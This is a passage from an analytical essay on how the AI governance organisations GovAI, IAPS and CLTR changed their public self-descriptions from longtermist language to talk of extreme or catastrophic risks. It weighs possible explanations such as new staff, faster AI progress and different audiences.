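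The letters and papers suggest that people can share goals without sharing reasons or working together. Signatories who feared extinction and signatories who feared job losses supported the same demand, and safety and ethics researchers study some of the same problems but write most of their papers separately. GovAI's survey is weaker evidence of broad agreement than its 98% figures suggest, because most of its respondents were probably already in or close to the safety camp.

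The measures may not agree at all about an individual researcher. An economist at GovAI might know the longtermist literature well, have never signed an open letter, and present a paper on AI regulation at a machine-learning conference. Rethink Priorities might have invited her as an expert on longtermist governance. Roytburg and Miller's keywords could put her in the ethics camp, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of institutions would put her in the safety camp. A search of the open letters would not find her name. None of these methods involves asking her which camp she belongs to, though she could give a clear answer.

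## How the organisations changed their descriptions of themselves

Researchers seldom say in public which camp they belong to, but their organisations have to describe themselves to donors, applicants and officials. GovAI, IAPS and CLTR have all reworded these descriptions. Comparing the versions shows how each organisation wanted to be seen and roughly when that changed, though the reasons are harder to work out.

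### GovAI

When GovAI left Oxford in 2021, it wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about supporting "the longtermist AI governance community". Ben Garfinkel, who has led GovAI since then, does not use the word "longtermist" when he states its purpose in his introductions to the annual reports. He posted the first of these introductions on the same forum. The later ones, beginning with the *Annual Report 2023* (2024), open glossier documents on GovAI's own website.

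| Year covered | GovAI's purpose, according to Garfinkel |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "helping humanity navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI" |
| 2023 | to "positively shape AI's lasting impact on the world" |
| 2024 | to "help institutions make better AI governance decisions" |
| 2025 | to "help decision-makers navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI" |

The first and last versions are almost identical, except that the first describes GovAI as helping humanity and the last as helping decision-makers. The change replaces a term that can include people not yet born with one for current officials and executives. Of the four versions, only the 2023 one hints at the long run, with the phrase "lasting impact". Yet Garfinkel wrote in the first introduction that GovAI's "fundamental mission has not changed", so he apparently didn't think that leaving out "longtermist" made it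 a different organisation.

On its About page in September 2025, GovAI named threats to security as its central focus. It wanted to understand the risks that general-purpose AI poses today and the "more extreme risks" it could pose later. It also supported work on unemployment, inequality, privacy and unaccountable decisions by companies, because it believed the solutions to many of these problems were intertwined. It said it was founded within FHI in 2018. On a later version of the page, GovAI writes about helping decision-makers, adds economics and military adoption as topics, and traces its founding to Yale in 2016. It still mentions Oxford but no longer names FHI.

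The new date is poor evidence that GovAI was trying to hide its longtermist origins, because GovAI was already counting from 2016 in its report on 2023, and the September 2025 page listed the Yale group as a predecessor. The omission of FHI's name is more suggestive, but FHI closed in 2024 and its name would mean very little to new readers, so GovAI might have dropped it even if it was proud of the connection.

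GovAI, too, had already studied economics and military affairs. Garfinkel's list of its 2021 publications includes work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on how developing countries could cope with AI's economic effects. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compared AI to electricity and argued that such technologies change armed forces broadly but slowly. Korinek also wrote a report with Philip Trammell for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute on wages and growth under transformative AI, so an interest in wages did not mean that someone had given up on longtermism. The bigger change came in 2023, when GovAI hired Sam Manning, its first staff researcher on the effects of labour automation.

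In 2025 Manning and four co-authors took earlier estimates of how much language models could affect different jobs and extended them to whole companies. According to GovAI, an average of 17% of the tasks done by an American company's workforce are directly exposed to language models, rising to 47% if the company partly integrates the models into the software its staff use. A labour ministry could use those figures even if it had no interest in catastrophe. People without that interest could also use GovAI's comparison of data-centre costs, which suggested that American companies were building in the Emirates for reasons such as subsidies or hedging against delays at home.

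GovAI added more conventional policy research, such as economics, without giving up the work on extreme risks from AI that an effective altruist donor would recognise. That year it set up two teams, one on how companies manage risk and the other on particular threats. The second team studied bioterrorism and planned to publish studies of attacks on the electrical grid, new computer worms and chemical weapons.

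### IAPS and CLTR

IAPS's launch text gave its mission as reducing the risks from advanced AI and mentioned neither longtermism nor effective altruism, so IAPS had no longtermist label to remove. Within weeks, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* described IAPS's funder, Rethink Priorities, as "an effective altruism-linked think tank" and traced the money to Open Philanthropy.

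Even this launch text may not be exactly what IAPS wrote in 2023. Semafor quoted the mission as being about "frontier AI systems", and the launch notice on Rethink Priorities' website uses the same phrase. IAPS's own page now has "advanced AI systems", so somebody probably edited it. The change is trivial, but it is a reason to prefer dated copies and other people's quotations to old web pages that are still online.

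The later changes are larger. In an undated EA Forum description, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, the aim is to "understand and manage" risks rather than reduce them. On its current home page, IAPS offers to help policymakers and industry leaders "protect innovation while navigating high-magnitude risks and opportunities". At launch, it had a team working on questions such as how to set up an agency to regulate advanced AI. It now works in three areas: frontier security, compute and international strategy. It describes its work as being where AI meets national security and geopolitics.

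But IAPS has also become more willing to mention the most dramatic possibilities. It now says that it studies AI "from today's most advanced models to potential AGI and superintelligence", two terms it did not use in the launch text. One of its featured reports, *Differential Automation*, explains how to direct AI-driven research towards safety and security. This resembles what Bostrom, in his 2002 paper on existential risks, called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A congressional aide would see a sensible proposal about research funding, though a reader who knew the longtermist literature would probably notice the resemblance.

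CLTR chose its public language early. Co-founder Sophie Dannreuther's biography on CSER's website describes CLTR as connecting policymakers with academics who study "long-term challenges". By June 2021, when CLTR published *Future Proof*, by Ord and colleagues, the main term was "extreme risks". *Future Proof* opened with how Britain rebuilt its economy and founded the National Health Service after the Second World War. It offered the government "an insurance policy" and said that investing tens of millions of pounds could achieve a great deal of progress. A minister concerned only about the next pandemic could accept all of this.

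CLTR still uses the comparison with insurance. It defines extreme risks as "high impact threats with global reach" and treats COVID-19 as one, though the pandemic was not an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. The subjects it works on, however, have moved closer to the usual longtermist priorities. An older EA Forum entry lists climate change alongside AI and biosecurity, but CLTR now says extreme climate impacts are outside its current focus.

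CLTR is also the most open of the three about where its ideas come from. Its listed inspirations include the academic study of existential risk, private-sector risk management, civil service reform, social justice and "some of the ideas of effective altruism", mainly the practice of choosing problems that are important, neglected and tractable. The page mentions ChatGPT, so CLTR must have revised it after the chatbot came out at the end of November 2022. FTX had already collapsed by then, which gave CLTR good reason to leave out effective altruism, but it either kept or added the reference.

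### Longtermism and "global catastrophic risks"

In a November 2023 quick take, Tom Barnes wrote that over about six months effective altruist organisations had begun to talk less about longtermism and more about global catastrophic risks, or GCRs (Barnes 2023). Open Philanthropy, for example, had renamed its "EA Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "GCR Capacity Building".

Barnes guessed that the reason was almost entirely public relations. He expected the new language to bring in more money and people, since even those who care only about people alive today don't want a global catastrophe. But he worried that longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes would suffer, and that the community would reason less well.

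Some people who replied to Barnes's *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* rejected his explanation. A technical AI safety researcher who was not a longtermist objected that talk of public relations made it sound as if everyone doing the work was a longtermist. This researcher thought the new language would help build a coalition that included people with other motives. A researcher at Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give more, said the charity had changed its wording for much the same reason. This second researcher found longtermism "very compelling" and was disappointed to see others moving away from it.

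Another reply seems to be from Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, who had publicly recommended putting existential risk ahead of effective altruism when recruiting people. She said she had drafted her argument in summer 2022, before the FTX collapse, and that publicity was not her main reason. She thought many people doing outreach wanted to talk about AI or catastrophic risk but used "longtermism" out of habit. The prospect of advanced AI arriving sooner had since strengthened her preference for the new term. She still thought the older words were useful for what they mean.

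The two terms differ in meaning. A virus that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but a longtermist might think that civilisation would recover and therefore give it much less weight than extinction. One critic in the thread thought it misleading for longtermists to win people over by saying that AI might kill them and everyone they know, if they would disregard any catastrophe that left more than one person in 10,000 alive.

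Researchers at GovAI have said less about the labels. Anderljung (2022) wrote on the EA Forum, in *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*, that the team would develop policy mainly "from a long-run perspective". In his review of 2021, Garfinkel thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism for its help and said he was proud to belong to the AI governance community. He thought its members shared an impulse to do good and a belief that this century's most important challenges would be closely connected to AI. He clearly identified with the field, but people could belong to the community he described without ever having thought about the distant future.

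### Arguments against dividing the near term from the long term

Before most of this rewording, some researchers close to these organisations had argued that it was a mistake to sort AI's problems by how soon they might arise. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to splitting the debate into near-term and long-term camps, and called for more attention to the connections between them. One such connection is that a government that creates an inspectorate to audit hiring software will have trained inspectors and legal powers when it needs to audit something more dangerous.

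In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that people who use the terms "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: whether a problem comes from today's AI or from much more advanced systems, whether its effects are immediate or far off, how certain it is, and how extreme it could be. Luca Righetti's GovAI work on bioterrorism shows why these questions need separating. The attack he considers is a near-term problem because it could happen within a few years, but his estimate is highly uncertain and the harm could be extreme, which people associate with long-term problems.

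In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way for the two groups to work together. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. For example, someone who fears discrimination and someone who fears extinction could both support a rule that companies must report serious AI incidents, without either having to persuade the other.

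None of these papers can have been a response to FTX or to the newspaper investigations of 2023. They also came from inside the community. Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked at FHI and now sits on GovAI's board, Prunkl wrote a paper with Dafoe and Anderljung, and Whittlestone co-wrote *Future Proof*. When GovAI writes that the solutions to different AI risks are intertwined, it repeats an argument that people in its own network have made for years.

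The papers also make it harder to tell why an organisation doesn't mention longtermism. An organisation that took Stix and Maas's advice would describe its policies and say little about its ultimate reasons for them. So would one that followed Shulman and Thornley's later advice to rely on cost-benefit analysis. From the outside, either would look the same as an organisation whose staff had stopped believing in longtermism.

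### Four explanations

There is little sign that the researchers changed their minds. If they had, we would expect some of them to say so, particularly to other effective altruists, and to drop any projects that made sense only for the sake of distant generations. They may still have changed their minds, since people who gradually lose interest in an idea rarely announce it, and GovAI had few such projects to drop.

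The work of Jonas Schuett, now Jonas Freund, shows how ambiguous a change of topic can be. In 2021 he and two colleagues wrote up a survey on AI existential risk scenarios for the EA Forum. In 2025 he led a survey with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on risk thresholds for advanced AI. He may have moved on from existential risk, but developers use such thresholds to decide when a system is too dangerous, so he may equally have found a practical way to address the same worry.

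New staff are a second possible cause. GovAI and IAPS have both hired people with no background in effective altruism, and more mid-career people have applied to GovAI. Some of the old team have also left, including Anne le Roux, who helped set up GovAI as an independent organisation and went to Anthropic in 2023. If newcomers caused the change, the wording should differ according to who wrote it, but Garfinkel, a member since the group was at Yale, signed all four of GovAI's statements. Co-founder Peter Wildeford has also stayed at IAPS. The explanation fits CLTR a little better, since its founders came from the civil service, but CLTR had their outlook from the start. New staff may still have affected the wording indirectly, because an organisation that recruits lawyers and diplomats has to describe itself in words they understand.

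The third explanation is that AI improved so quickly that its dangers stopped seeming long-term. Garfinkel gives this some support in the report on 2025. He recalls that GovAI began with the speculative premise that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades, and writes that the transformation has begun. In one of GovAI's forecasting studies, language models had already passed levels of capability that experts had not expected until after 2030. The reply, which seems to be Zabel's, also gives faster progress as a reason for preferring the new vocabulary.

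On this account, organisations would be expected to talk less about the long term and more openly about extremely advanced AI, as IAPS did when it added AGI and superintelligence to its description of itself. But some changes came too early to fit this account. *Future Proof* used the language of insurance in 2021, and when Anderljung announced GovAI's policy team in August 2022, before ChatGPT, he was already asking what governments and laboratories should do "in the next few years".

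Rapid progress also doesn't refute longtermism, which is a view about whose interests count, not a forecast of when AI will become dangerous. Future generations would lose just as much if an AI system killed everyone in 2030 as they would if it did so in 2090. But if the danger could come by 2030, longtermists no longer need to mention future generations to persuade a minister, because the minister would be at risk too.

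The remaining explanation, that the organisations changed their language because their readers changed, has the best evidence. If it is right, the same people should write differently for different readers at the same time, as they did in 2021. *Future Proof*, which Toby Ord co-wrote, presented its proposals to ministers as an insurance policy. In the same year GovAI, writing for effective altruists, referred to the "longtermist AI governance community" and named Ord among those likely to be prominently involved in its new organisation. Ord's beliefs need not have changed between the two documents.

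GovAI also switched from British to American spelling. The words "organisational", "programmes" and "labour" in its report on 2023 became "organizational", "programs" and "labor" a year later. The switch has nothing to do with moral philosophy. In the 2023 report, GovAI said it wanted to work more with American policymakers. It also had a financial reason to think about new readers, since it planned to hire a full-time fundraiser and find a wider range of donors.

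The political attacks that began in 2023 must have made effective altruist language riskier to use, but *Future Proof* shows that people in the network could write without it well before then. The audience does not explain every choice of words either. CLTR mentions effective altruism on a page that any official can read, and Garfinkel left out "longtermist" when writing on the movement's own forum.

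A stronger test would be to compare what GovAI and IAPS write today for officials with what they write for effective altruist donors. If they still call themselves longtermist in grant applications, the change on their websites is mostly presentation. If they have dropped the word from the applications too, where it would do them no harm and might help, then their researchers have probably stopped thinking of their work as longtermist.
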